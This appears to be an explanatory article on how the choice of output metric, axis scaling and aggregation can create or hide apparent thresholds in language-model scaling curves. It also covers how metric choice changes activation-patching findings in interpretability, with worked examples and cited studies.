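# How the Choice of Output Metric Creates or Hides Apparent Thresholds in Model Behavior

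## What is an output metric, and what counts as a threshold?

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To measure how well a model does something, researchers give it questions or tasks and use a rule, called an output metric, to turn its outputs into a number. The most familiar metric is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, but there are many others, and researchers can apply several of them to the same outputs.

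The choice of metric can even reverse a trend. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports an extreme case from a forecasting benchmark. Under a metric that checked each forecast against a single cutoff, more capable models forecast better, with a correlation of +0.50 between capability and performance. Under a metric that scored the whole range of outcomes in the forecast, they did worse at long horizons, with a correlation of −0.42. Both metrics scored the same kind of forecast from the same models. Usually the metric changes only the trend's shape, so that a quantity that climbs gradually under one metric seems to leap under another. Both effects arise because each scoring step discards information. Following a single question from the model to a verdict makes this easiest to see.

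### From logits to probabilities

Take the question "Is 91 a prime number? (A) Yes (B) No". The right answer is B, since 91 is 7 times 13. After reading the question, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Suppose the logit of "B" is 5 and the logit of "A" is 3. The softmax function converts the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

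where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. This step discards the common level of the logits. Adding 1 to every logit leaves every probability where it was, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe a lone logit as a "somewhat unprincipled" thing to measure. The gaps between logits survive, though. The logit difference is the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong answer:

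$$\Delta = z_{\text{correct}} - z_{\text{wrong}} = 5 - 3 = 2$$

The log-probability of an answer is the logarithm of its probability, and its negative is the loss on that answer:

$$\log p_i = z_i - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Taking the logarithm of a probability loses no information, because exponentiating recovers the probability. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a normalizing term that is the same for every token, so subtracting one log-probability from another cancels that term and leaves the difference between the logits.

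The log-probability of an answer with several tokens is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) points out that every extra token adds another negative term, so the shortest option often wins just because it is short. Evaluators can correct for this by dividing the sum by the number of tokens or bytes, though the two corrections can favour different options.

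### From probabilities to an answer

Some of the model's probability goes to tokens that are not options at all, such as "The" or a line break. Say that these take 20% of it, leaving about 0.70 for B and 0.10 for A. For multiple-choice questions, evaluators commonly drop everything except the options and rescale what remains so that it sums to 1. With two options, the result depends only on the logit difference:

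$$p_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\Delta}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.88$$

Rescaling hides how much probability the model put on answers in the required form. A model that put 0.0088 on B, 0.0012 on A, and nearly all the rest on unrelated text would also score 0.88.

One way to choose an answer is to take the option with the highest probability. This discards the size of its lead and makes the result depend on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong options. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a four-option question on which the correct option has a probability of 0.4. With that probability fixed, the model is right if the other three options have 0.2 each and wrong if one of them has all 0.6.

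The other method is to sample an answer by drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities. Of the runs in which the example model picks an option, about 88 in 100 give B and the rest give A, whereas taking the most probable option gives B every time. A single draw reveals little about the probabilities, but repeated draws recover some of that information. Metrics such as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, use repeated draws.

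Evaluators choose a scoring method partly based on the model. According to Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, scoring by log-probability is more common for models that have only been pretrained, which lack a question-and-answer format, while scoring generated answers is standard for models with further training. The choice also depends on access, since many commercial interfaces do not expose log-probabilities. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a multiple-choice test of higher-level mathematics, ranks the options by log-probability for models with public weights and uses generated text for closed models. A gap between an open and a closed model on such a test may therefore come partly from the difference in scoring method.

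### From an answer to a score

Accuracy gives each question a 1 or a 0 and averages over the $N$ questions in the test:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_q = y_q]$$

Here $\hat{y}_q$ is the model's answer, $y_q$ is the correct one, and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Exact match applies the same idea to a whole string of $m$ tokens:

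$$\text{Exact match}_q = \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_{q,1} = y_{q,1} \text{ and } \ldots \text{ and } \hat{y}_{q,m} = y_{q,m}]$$

with nothing added or left out. A long sum with one wrong digit scores 0, and so does gibberish. So, quite often, does a correct answer in the wrong format, and Lambert warns that scores can plummet when the format a test expects differs from the one a model tends to use.

The Brier score keeps the probabilities. It adds up the squared gaps between the probabilities of the options and the true answer, and lower is better:

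$$\text{Brier}_q = \sum_i \left(\mathbb{1}[i = y_q] - p_i\right)^2$$

The Brier score on the question about 91 is $(1 - 0.88)^2 + (0 - 0.12)^2$, or 0.0288. For yes-or-no questions, many papers keep only one of the two terms, which halves the score to 0.0144. Under that convention, a forecaster who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25, the baseline that *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses. Anyone comparing Brier scores across papers has to check which version each paper uses.

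The table below shows what the different metrics make of the same two-option question as the logit difference varies, using the one-term Brier score.

| Logit difference | Probability of correct answer | Log-probability | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 | 0.776 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.475 | −0.744 | 0.276 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.525 | −0.644 | 0.226 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 | 0.014 | 1 |
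| 4 | 0.982 | −0.018 | 0.0003 | 1 |

Accuracy counts an answer as correct whether the logit difference is 0.1, 2 or 4. When the difference moves from −0.1 to 0.1, the model barely changes, but the score goes from 0 to 1. *Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026), which scores forecasting systems, reports the Brier score alongside accuracy for this reason.

The continuous metrics also disagree with one another. When the logit difference doubles from 2 to 4, the Brier score hardly moves because it was already close to its floor. The metrics differ most on confident mistakes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calculates the penalty for assigning a probability of 0.99 to something false. The penalty is 0.98 under the one-term Brier score, which cannot exceed 1, and 4.6 under the loss, which has no upper limit.

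A metric also needs a rule for scoring refusals, and that rule can affect the score more than all the choices described above. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests of an Anthropic model whose safeguards made it refuse many science questions. The testing company Vals AI ran the model on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions. The model scored 93.18% when another Anthropic model answered the questions it refused. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and fell from second place to 94th.

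### From many scores to a verdict

An average doesn't show which questions a model got right, so two models that both score 50% may have no correct answers in common. The average also depends on how the questions are weighted. MMLU, a popular test, covers 57 subjects of unequal size, and Biderman and colleagues note that averaging over subjects instead of over questions shifts results by several percentage points. A high average doesn't always show skill either. In *Alignment Forecasting*, forecasters predict whether a given kind of misbehaviour will appear in a model after training on given data. It appears in only about 22% of cases, so a forecaster who always says no is right about 78% of the time.

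Finally, someone compares the average with a cutoff. If the cutoff is 80%, a model that scores 79% gets the same verdict, "below", as a model that scores 20%. Lambert cites a project that found standard deviations of 0.25 to 1.5 points on most tests of this type with the set-up held constant, so at the upper end of that range a second run could easily score above the cutoff. The logit difference of 2 is now only a small part of what determines a single yes-or-no result.

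Most curves in this field plot a metric against scale, meaning the size of a model and the amount of effort that went into it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) measures scale by training compute and by the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. It is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so a model with 12 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens takes about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs.

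### Three senses of "threshold"

People use the word "threshold" for three different things on such curves, and a good deal of confusion comes from sliding between them.

An apparent threshold is a point at which a plotted score seems to change suddenly. If the logit difference on the question about 91 rises from −0.1 to 0.1 between one model in a family and a somewhat larger one, accuracy on that question jumps from 0 to 1 even though the models themselves haven't changed abruptly. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) describes such a jump as "evidence about the metric and the crossing point".

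An underlying transition is a rapid change in the model itself, which shows up in continuous metrics or in the model's internals. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) tracked several continuous measures of small models' language during training, including word length and vocabulary make-up, and found that a number of them changed abruptly at the same time. None of these measures has a pass mark, so a scoring artefact is an unlikely explanation. However, measures of text alone cannot show what changed inside the models.

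A decision threshold is a cutoff at which a developer or regulator has agreed to act. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, applies two of them to chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold is whether the model can meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and the company judged that it could. The higher one is whether the model can stand in for the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, and the company judged that it could not yet do so. Thresholds of this kind are often stated in words rather than numbers, which can leave the metric unclear. In April, Anthropic (2026) had to clarify that another of its thresholds, about AI compressing two years of progress into one, meant a doubled rate of progress in AI capabilities, because readers could also take it to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity.

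Any of the three can occur without the others. A smooth curve still crosses a cutoff somewhere, and a real transition can go unnoticed on a test where the model already scores close to 100%.

Researchers in several areas need to know whether a jump comes from the model or from the scoring. In interpretability, the study of how models work inside, researchers use activation patching: they replace an internal activation with one from another run and measure the change in output. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, so the same component can look trivial or decisive. The question also arises in the debate over emergent abilities, which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda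 and Koyejo (2023) found that more than 92% of the cases claimed on one large benchmark appeared under two metrics, both all-or-nothing. In dangerous-capability tests, the problem also affects decisions based on the score. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation, but the company classified the result as inconclusive because the test seemed to have hit its ceiling and the targets of the manipulation were simulated people.

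## How can a metric turn steady change into a jump, or a jump into steady change?

Suppose a model's logit difference on some question rises by the same amount each time its developer doubles the training compute. A chart of the model's scores may still stay flat for many doublings and then rise sharply, because of how the logits are converted into scores and plotted. This distortion has several sources, each simple enough to work out by hand.

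### The slope of the sigmoid

The formula for the probability on a two-option question, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, has an S-shaped graph called the sigmoid. Its slope is

$$\frac{dp}{d\Delta} = \frac{e^{-\Delta}}{(1+e^{-\Delta})^2} = p(1-p)$$

The slope of the probability $p$ against the logit difference is largest when $p$ is 0.5, where it equals 0.25, and shrinks towards zero as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. Adding 2 to a logit difference of −1 raises $p$ from 0.27 to 0.73, but adding 2 to a logit difference of −6 raises it only from 0.0025 to 0.018. In both cases the odds, $p/(1-p)$, grow by the same factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

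If the logit difference climbs steadily from −6 to 6 over twelve doublings of compute, the probability rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, with about three quarters of the total rise in the middle four doublings. But four doublings are a sixteenfold increase in compute, so the sigmoid alone makes the rise uneven without producing a sudden jump.

### Steps that must all be right

Many tasks are scored as correct only if every step is correct. If a task has $L$ independent steps and each succeeds with probability $p$, the success rate on the whole task is $p^L$. With 100 steps, a per-step success rate of 0.90 gives 0.003%, 0.95 gives 0.6%, and 0.99 gives 37%. The first improvement multiplies the whole-task success rate more than two hundredfold but still leaves it below 1%. Over the same range, the expected number of failed steps falls from 10 to 5 to 1, and success becomes common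 only when that number reaches about one.

Schaeffer and colleagues base their account of emergent abilities on this formula. They assume that the loss per token falls smoothly as a power of model size, and treat token errors as independent. The table below shows an example with a 20-token answer and a loss that halves with every tenfold increase in model size.

| Relative model size | Loss per token | Probability of each token | Expected wrong tokens | Exact match |
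|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 6.6 | 0.03% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 3.6 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 1.9 | 13.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.0 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.025 | 0.98 | 0.5 | 60.7% |

The number of wrong tokens drops substantially in the first two rows, while exact match stays close to zero. A reader who saw only the exact-match column would place the start of the improvement one or two orders of magnitude too late.

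It is tempting to conclude that long tasks make curves steeper. Mostly they move them. If each step is a choice between two options with logit difference $\Delta$, the slope of the success rate is

$$\frac{d(p^L)}{d\Delta} = L\,p^L(1-p)$$

which peaks at $p = L/(L+1)$, or equivalently at $\Delta = \ln L$. For a single step the peak slope is 0.25, at a logit difference of 0. For 100 steps it is 0.37, at a logit difference of 4.6. So the peak is only about half as steep again, but it comes much later. The bigger change in shape is at the foot of the curve. As the logit difference goes from 2 below the steepest point to 2 above it, success on a single step rises from 12% to 88%, and success on 100 steps rises from 0.08% to 87%. The long task starts from a much flatter floor, and that makes the take-off look abrupt.

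Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that independence is an idealization, and real results can be better or worse than it predicts. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested it in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately easy task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and had the models keep a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, the chance of an unbroken run would stay above one half for about 69 turns, but even the best of these models fell below one half within 15. Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, and it fell further when the researchers planted false totals in the record of earlier turns. Models that reasoned in writing before answering did not become less accurate because of their earlier mistakes.

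Errors can also cluster in certain questions, which has the opposite effect. Suppose half the questions on a test have a per-step success rate of 1 and the other half have 0.90. The average is 0.95, so the formula predicts a 0.6% success rate over 100 steps. The true rate is 50%, because the model never fails on the easy half. Putting an average into $p^L$ therefore understates success whenever questions differ in difficulty, and the real curve climbs more gradually than the formula predicts.

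### Taking the top answer

As with the question about 91, the score on a single question is a step if the evaluator takes the most probable option. (Sampling the answer instead would replace the step with the sigmoid.) A test averages many such steps, so its curve depends on how widely the questions differ. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, writes the score as the probability that a continuous latent quantity exceeds a cutoff:

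$$A_s = \mathbb{P}(Z_s > \tau)$$

where $s$ is the scale of the model, $Z_s$ the latent quantity and $\tau$ the cutoff. Say that the logit differences on a test follow a bell curve whose mean rises from −1 to 1 as the model grows. If their standard deviation is 2, accuracy goes from 31% to 69%. If it is 0.25, accuracy goes from practically zero to practically 100%. A test made of near-identical questions, such as sums with the same number of digits, is therefore much more likely to show a jump than a test of mixed difficulty.

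### Too few questions

A score on a 100-question test cannot fall between 0 and 1%. If a model's true success rate is 0.2%, the chance that it gets none of the questions right is $0.998^{100}$, or about 82%. With 1,000 questions, the chance is still 13.5%. In the 20-token example above, the smallest model would almost certainly score zero on 100 questions, and its true exact-match rate could rise tenfold with little change in its score.

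Schaeffer and colleagues define the resolution of a test as one divided by its number of questions. Sampling noise makes it coarser in practice. For a model with a true success rate of 50%, the standard error on 100 questions is 5 percentage points, so a real gain of 5 points can easily go undetected. They also point out that small tests distort all-or-nothing metrics the most, because $p^L$ shrinks so fast that the scores of weaker models fall below the resolution.

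Gaps in model size have a similar effect. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The largest is about 26 times the size of the next largest, and a chart shows any change between those two sizes as a single line segment.

### Averages that hide jumps

Conversely, averaging can make sudden changes look steady. Suppose a model family scores 0% on each of ten equally weighted tasks up to some amount of compute, which differs by task, and 100% beyond it. If the ten jumps come at ten successive doublings of compute, the average rises from 0 to 100% by 10 points per doubling. This steady rise depends on the jumps being spread out and the tasks having equal weight. If one task supplied half of the questions, its jump alone would raise the average by 50 points.

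An average can also hide changes that cancel out. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) tests language models throughout training for agreement attraction, the error of matching a verb to a nearby noun instead of its subject ("the key to the cabinets are"). At some points, performance improved substantially on some subsets of sentences and worsened substantially on others, while the aggregate score changed relatively little.

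Mixing different kinds of questions can even produce a jump that doesn't appear in any one kind. Zhao describes tests that combine easy and hard questions, where losses on one kind offset gains on the other. Suppose that, over five successively larger models, accuracy on the hard half rises steadily (10, 20, 30, 40, 50%), while accuracy on the easy half falls and then levels off (80, 70, 60, 60, 60%). The average is then 45, 45, 45, 50, 55%. Progress seems to begin at the fourth model, though accuracy on the hard questions rose at the same rate throughout.

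### A theory of smooth totals made of sudden parts

The total loss of language models falls very smoothly with scale, roughly as a power law. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that this smooth curve is an average over a great many small jumps. Their theory has three hypotheses. What a network learns comes in discrete units, or quanta, each of which it either has or lacks. Some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and well-trained networks acquire the most useful ones first. And the frequency with which prediction calls on each quantum follows a power law, so that the $k$-th most useful one matters on a fraction of samples

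$$f_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

Suppose further that each sample depends on one quantum, with loss $b$ before the network acquires it and $a$ afterwards. A network with the first $n$ quanta then has an average loss of

$$\ell_n = a + (b-a)\sum_{k>n} f_k \;\approx\; a + c\,n^{-\alpha}$$

where $c$ is a constant. The sum covers the quanta still missing, and replacing it with an integral gives the power law. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, $n$ is proportional to the number of parameters $N$, and the reducible part of the loss falls as $N^{-\alpha}$. If a network needs a fixed number of examples to acquire a quantum, then $n$ grows with the amount of data $D$ only as $D^{1/(\alpha+1)}$, because later quanta are rarer, and the reducible loss falls as $D^{-\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$.

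With $\alpha = 0.4$, doubling the parameters cuts the reducible loss by 24%, and doubling the data cuts it by 18%. The first quantum is needed about 630 times as often as the hundredth. Learning the hundredth may greatly improve performance on the samples that need it, but it barely changes the total loss.

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data built to satisfy its assumptions. They trained small networks on 500 subtasks, each of which required deciding whether three particular bits of a string contained an odd or even number of ones. Subtask frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha = 0.4$. Average loss fell as a power law, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped, at a scale that differed between subtasks. Loss has no threshold for success, so the metric did not create these drops. The experiment shows that the mechanism can work, but not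 that natural language has the required structure.

The evidence from language was more mixed. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss on about 10 million tokens across Pythia, a family of open models. The loss fell abruptly at one model size on some tokens, but improved at several sizes on most. The latter tokens fit the theory if they depend on several quanta, but allowing for that makes the theory hard to refute, and the researchers concede that a smooth underlying process might be the simpler explanation. They also warn that some of the abrupt drops could be noise, because they had only one training run per size.

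Later work has strengthened the case for sudden parts, at least over the course of training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, carried out more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion tokens of real text. They fitted the loss on each token with a sigmoid:

$$\ell_i(t) \approx \ell_i^{\text{post}} + h_i\left[1 - \sigma(\lambda_i(t-\tau_i))\right]$$

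Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, $h_i$ is the size of the drop, $\lambda_i$ its sharpness and $\tau_i$ the time it occurs. The drops had similar shapes and differed mainly in their timing, with many early and progressively fewer later. The researchers could use the average shape and the distribution of times to reconstruct how fast total loss falls, whether they varied training time, data or model size. In three runs with different random seeds, the loss on a given token fell at about the same point, so noise is an unlikely cause of the drops.

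These results don't fully agree with those on Pythia. A sigmoid can represent only one drop, and a broad sigmoid can fit a curve that contains several small steps. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) adds that we cannot tell from even a clean jump on a task whether the model acquired one reusable computation or several partial ones together.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for sudden changes during training without choosing the tasks in advance. Their method splits changes in loss by direction in the model's parameter space, then groups samples whose losses change together. In both synthetic arithmetic and English text, they found groups with interpretable breakthroughs that were not visible in the total loss.

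The evidence for the exact power laws is weaker. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps. A rival "domino" model in the same paper, in which a model starts learning each skill when it finishes the previous one, predicts that the two exponents are equal. Both models wrongly predict that extra parameters bring no improvement when a skill's frequency is exactly inversely proportional to its rank. The original theory also treats parameters and data as separate limits, whereas *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a version in which the two jointly determine how many quanta a model acquires.

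Whatever the exponents, a smooth total loss is compatible with abrupt change on any particular task. It therefore cannot by itself justify Schaeffer and colleagues' starting assumption that the loss on the task in question is smooth too.

### Floors and ceilings

A score can stay flat at either end of its scale while the model changes. For example, a model can raise the probability of a correct answer from 0.001 to 0.1 without improving its accuracy if it still gives another answer a higher probability. Progress can also be hidden inside the model. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) reports that models trained on algorithmic tasks at first performed poorly on both training and test data while gradually building up internal features relevant to the task, then suddenly mastered the whole task.

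At the high end, a rise in per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% cuts errors tenfold and lifts success on a task of 100 independent steps from 37% to 90%, though the rise itself looks negligible. Sinha and colleagues found this pattern in the running-total experiment. The larger models had almost the same first-turn accuracy, all close to 100%, but the number of turns they could complete kept growing with model size. Someone who looked only at single turns would have concluded that making models bigger no longer helped.

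### What rescaling preserves

On a two-option question, probability, log-probability and odds are all increasing functions of the logit difference. If model B scores higher than model A on that question under one of these metrics, it therefore scores higher under all of them. A discontinuity in the curve also appears under all of them, because a continuous, strictly increasing function cannot remove it. Converting between metrics does change the sizes of differences and the position of the steepest point, and it can change whether progress is speeding up or slowing down.

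Even the order of models is guaranteed to stay the same only on a single question, or when the conversion is applied after averaging. Suppose model A gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 on each of two questions, and model B gives it 0.98 on one and 0.40 on the other. A has the higher accuracy (100% against 50%) and the better one-term Brier score (0.16 against 0.18). B has the higher average probability (0.69 against 0.60) and the higher average log-probability (−0.47 against −0.51). A higher probability on any one question improves each of these metrics or leaves it unchanged, but the metrics differ in how much a gain on one question offsets a loss on another.

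### What the axes do

Changing an axis from linear to logarithmic is also a rescaling, and it can reverse the pattern that the same numbers appear to show. In the 20-token example, exact match on a linear vertical axis seems to take off around the third model. On a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances represent equal ratios, the curve levels off instead, because the first tenfold increase in size produces by far the largest rise, a factor of 55, and the last produces the smallest, a factor of 1.6. A logarithmic axis also cannot show zero, so a model with no successes does not appear on the chart.

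The horizontal axis matters just as much. With model size on a logarithmic axis, the exact-match curve in that example is steepest where accuracy is 37%, at a relative size of 1,000. On a linear axis, it is steepest where accuracy is 1.3%, at a relative size of about 8. The apparent threshold moves by a factor of about 130 in model size, although no score has changed. Similarly, the average of the ten tasks that jump at successive doublings is a straight line against the logarithm of compute, but on a linear axis it rises steeply and then flattens, with half of the jumps in the first 3% of the range.

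### Are continuous metrics neutral?

Switching to a continuous metric is a common remedy for apparent thresholds. It removes the jump caused by scoring only the model's top answer, but continuous metrics introduce other distortions. The table shows how fast each metric changes as the logit difference on a two-option question rises, with accuracy and a 100-step task for comparison.

| Metric | Change per unit of logit difference | Where it changes fastest |
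|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | $1$ | Same everywhere |
| Probability | $p(1-p)$ | $p = 0.5$ |
| Log-probability | $1-p$ | As $p$ approaches 0 |
| One-term Brier score | $-2p(1-p)^2$ | $p = 1/3$ |
| Accuracy | 0, except for one step | $p = 0.5$ |
| Success on 100 steps | $100\,p^{100}(1-p)$ | $p \approx 0.99$ |

Log-probability magnifies improvement near the floor and flattens it near the ceiling. Probability flattens both ends and magnifies the middle, which is why Heimersheim and Nanda call it "overly sharp" even though it is continuous. They illustrate this with a patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, using a prompt about the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Around layer 17, a modest rise in the logit difference became a jump in probability. Log-probability levelled off after that layer. The rank of the correct answer had jumped earlier, around layer 15, and reflected none of the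 other changes. The choice of metric also affects where an effect seems to be located. In one comparison in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023), a ratio measuring how concentrated the effects were on one token was 4.33 under probability and 1.22 under logit difference.

Additivity is a good reason to prefer logits, or the closely related log-odds, when studying the inside of a network. The network's components add their outputs together, and their separate contributions to a logit roughly add up too. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) chose log-odds for this reason when they ranked more than 1,000 components of a Llama 2 model in *Forbidden Facts*.

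The argument is weaker for comparisons between models of different sizes, because each doubling of training compute need not change logits by the same amount. If a model family's probability of answering correctly rose by exactly 0.10 with each doubling, the logit difference would rise unevenly, by 2.5 as the probability went from 0.01 to 0.11 but by only 0.4 as it went from 0.45 to 0.55.

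## Which metric should measure the effect of changing a model's internals?

The case for logits is stronger within a single network because of how a transformer, the standard design for language models, builds its output. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream. Each layer reads this list and adds to it the outputs of its attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and its MLP, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the final token into logits for the next token.

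Researchers use activation patching to find out which of these components matter for a particular behaviour. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The procedure has three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the Eiffel Tower prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt and the researcher records its output.
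3. In the patched run, the model processes the Colosseum prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activation with the one saved from the clean run.

If the patch moves the output from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component carries information that distinguishes the two landmarks. A component that only handles English grammar does much the same in both runs, so patching it changes little. The researcher repeats the third run for every component and compares the effects. With $\Delta$ as the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", the normalised effect of a patch is

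$$\text{Effect} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}{\Delta_{\text{clean}} - \Delta_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

An effect of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and an effect of 1 means that it fully restored the clean behaviour.

Putting clean activations into a corrupted run, as here, is called denoising, and it tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two can give different answers. If an output requires both A and B, restoring A alone does nothing, but corrupting A alone breaks the output. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone works, but corrupting A alone does nothing. Changing the output metric won't remove this disagreement, because it comes from the intervention.

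### Why logit differences nearly add up

The final residual stream is the sum of what all the components have added to it, $\sum_i c_i$, where the model's initial representation of the token counts as one of the $c_i$. The model divides this sum by a scale factor $s$ and multiplies it by a set of output weights $u$ for each token in the vocabulary. Leaving aside some details of the scaling step, the logit difference is therefore

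$$\Delta = \sum_i \frac{(u_{\text{correct}} - u_{\text{wrong}}) \cdot c_i}{s}$$

Each component contributes one term. The terms are only roughly independent, because a patch can alter $s$ and because later components respond to changes in earlier ones. For example, some models have backup heads that take over when a researcher disables the primary head. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that these backups replace about 70% of the lost contribution. If so, a noising experiment would show only about 30% of the primary head's importance.

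The components' effects on probability don't sum to the total effect, even when their effects on the logit difference do. Suppose the logit difference is −6 in the corrupted run and 6 in the clean run, and three identical components each contribute 4 to the gap.

| Components restored | Logit difference | Probability of correct answer | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.002 | Wrong |
| 1 | −2 | 0.119 | Wrong |
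| 2 | 2 | 0.881 | Right |
| 3 | 6 | 0.998 | Right |

Each of the three components accounts for a third of the effect when it is measured by logit difference. Restoring any one of them alone produces about 12% of the effect measured by probability, so the three together seem to explain only 35% of it. Yet whichever component the researcher restores second adds 76 percentage points.

Accuracy does worse. The answer stays wrong when any one component is restored and stays right when any one is corrupted in a clean run, so a researcher who used accuracy to test the components one at a time would conclude that none of them matters.

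### Where the metrics disagree in real models

In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues proposed that a model recalls facts in the middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject ("Tower" in the example). In one experiment, Zhang and Nanda examined this in GPT-2 XL using 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at every token position. They then added up the effects over all layers and divided the total at the last subject token by the total at the middle subject tokens. This ratio was 4.33 when they measured the effects by probability and 1.22 when they used logit difference.

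Those figures come from corrupting the input by swapping one subject for another. When the researchers instead added random noise to the model's initial representation of the subject, the ratio was 1.74 by probability and 0.77 by logit difference, so the last subject token mattered more than the middle ones by probability but less by logit difference. Changing the metric altered the ratio by a factor of 2.3 to 3.5, and changing the corruption method altered it by a factor of 1.6 to 2.5. The last subject token stands out much less by logit difference, so support for that part of the hypothesis depends heavily on the metric.

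Probability can also hide a component entirely. In the indirect object identification task, a model should complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". GPT-2 small does this well, but two of its attention heads, called negative heads, make the right answer less likely. To look for them, Zhang and Nanda corrupted the sentences by changing the second "John" to "Mary", patched each head in turn, and averaged the effects over 500 prompts. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean.

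Logit difference detected both negative heads, but probability missed one of them, head 11.10 (the numbers give its layer and its position in that layer). The mean effect on probability was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, so the cutoff for a negative head, two standard deviations below the mean, was −0.027. But the corrupted run gave the original answer an average probability of only 0.03, and a probability cannot fall below zero, so no effect could be lower than −0.03. Head 11.10 had an effect of −0.022, which missed the cutoff even though it removed almost three quarters of the remaining probability.

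A stronger corruption makes the problem worse. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer dropped to 0.0005. They could no longer detect either negative head using probability, but they still could using logit difference.

The choice of metric can also change which layer an effect appears in. In Heimersheim and Nanda's GPT-2 medium experiment, the rank of the correct answer jumped about two layers before its probability did, while the logit difference rose only modestly. This suggests that several layers each contribute to the effect, and that the jumps occur where their combined contribution crosses a range in which the metric is sensitive.

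### The case against relying on logit difference

The logit difference is the correct answer's logit minus the wrong answer's, so it rises when the correct answer gains or the wrong answer loses. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a patch that damages the model can therefore seem to repair it. The corrupted run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that breaks the model and pushes its output towards random guessing will reduce the wrong answer's lead.

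Suppose the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome" is 4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run, and these two tokens have all the probability in both runs. A patch then damages the model so badly that it gives all 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability.

| Metric | Clean | Corrupted | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Probability of "Paris" | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.00002 |
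| Log-probability of "Paris" | −0.02 | −4.0 | −10.8 |
| KL divergence from the clean run | 0 | 3.9 | 10.7 |

By the normalised formula, the patch has restored half of the clean behaviour, but the other three metrics all show that the output has moved further from it. (KL divergence, defined in the next part of this section, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another.) Checking the two logits separately also reveals the problem, because a real repair should normally raise the logit of "Paris".

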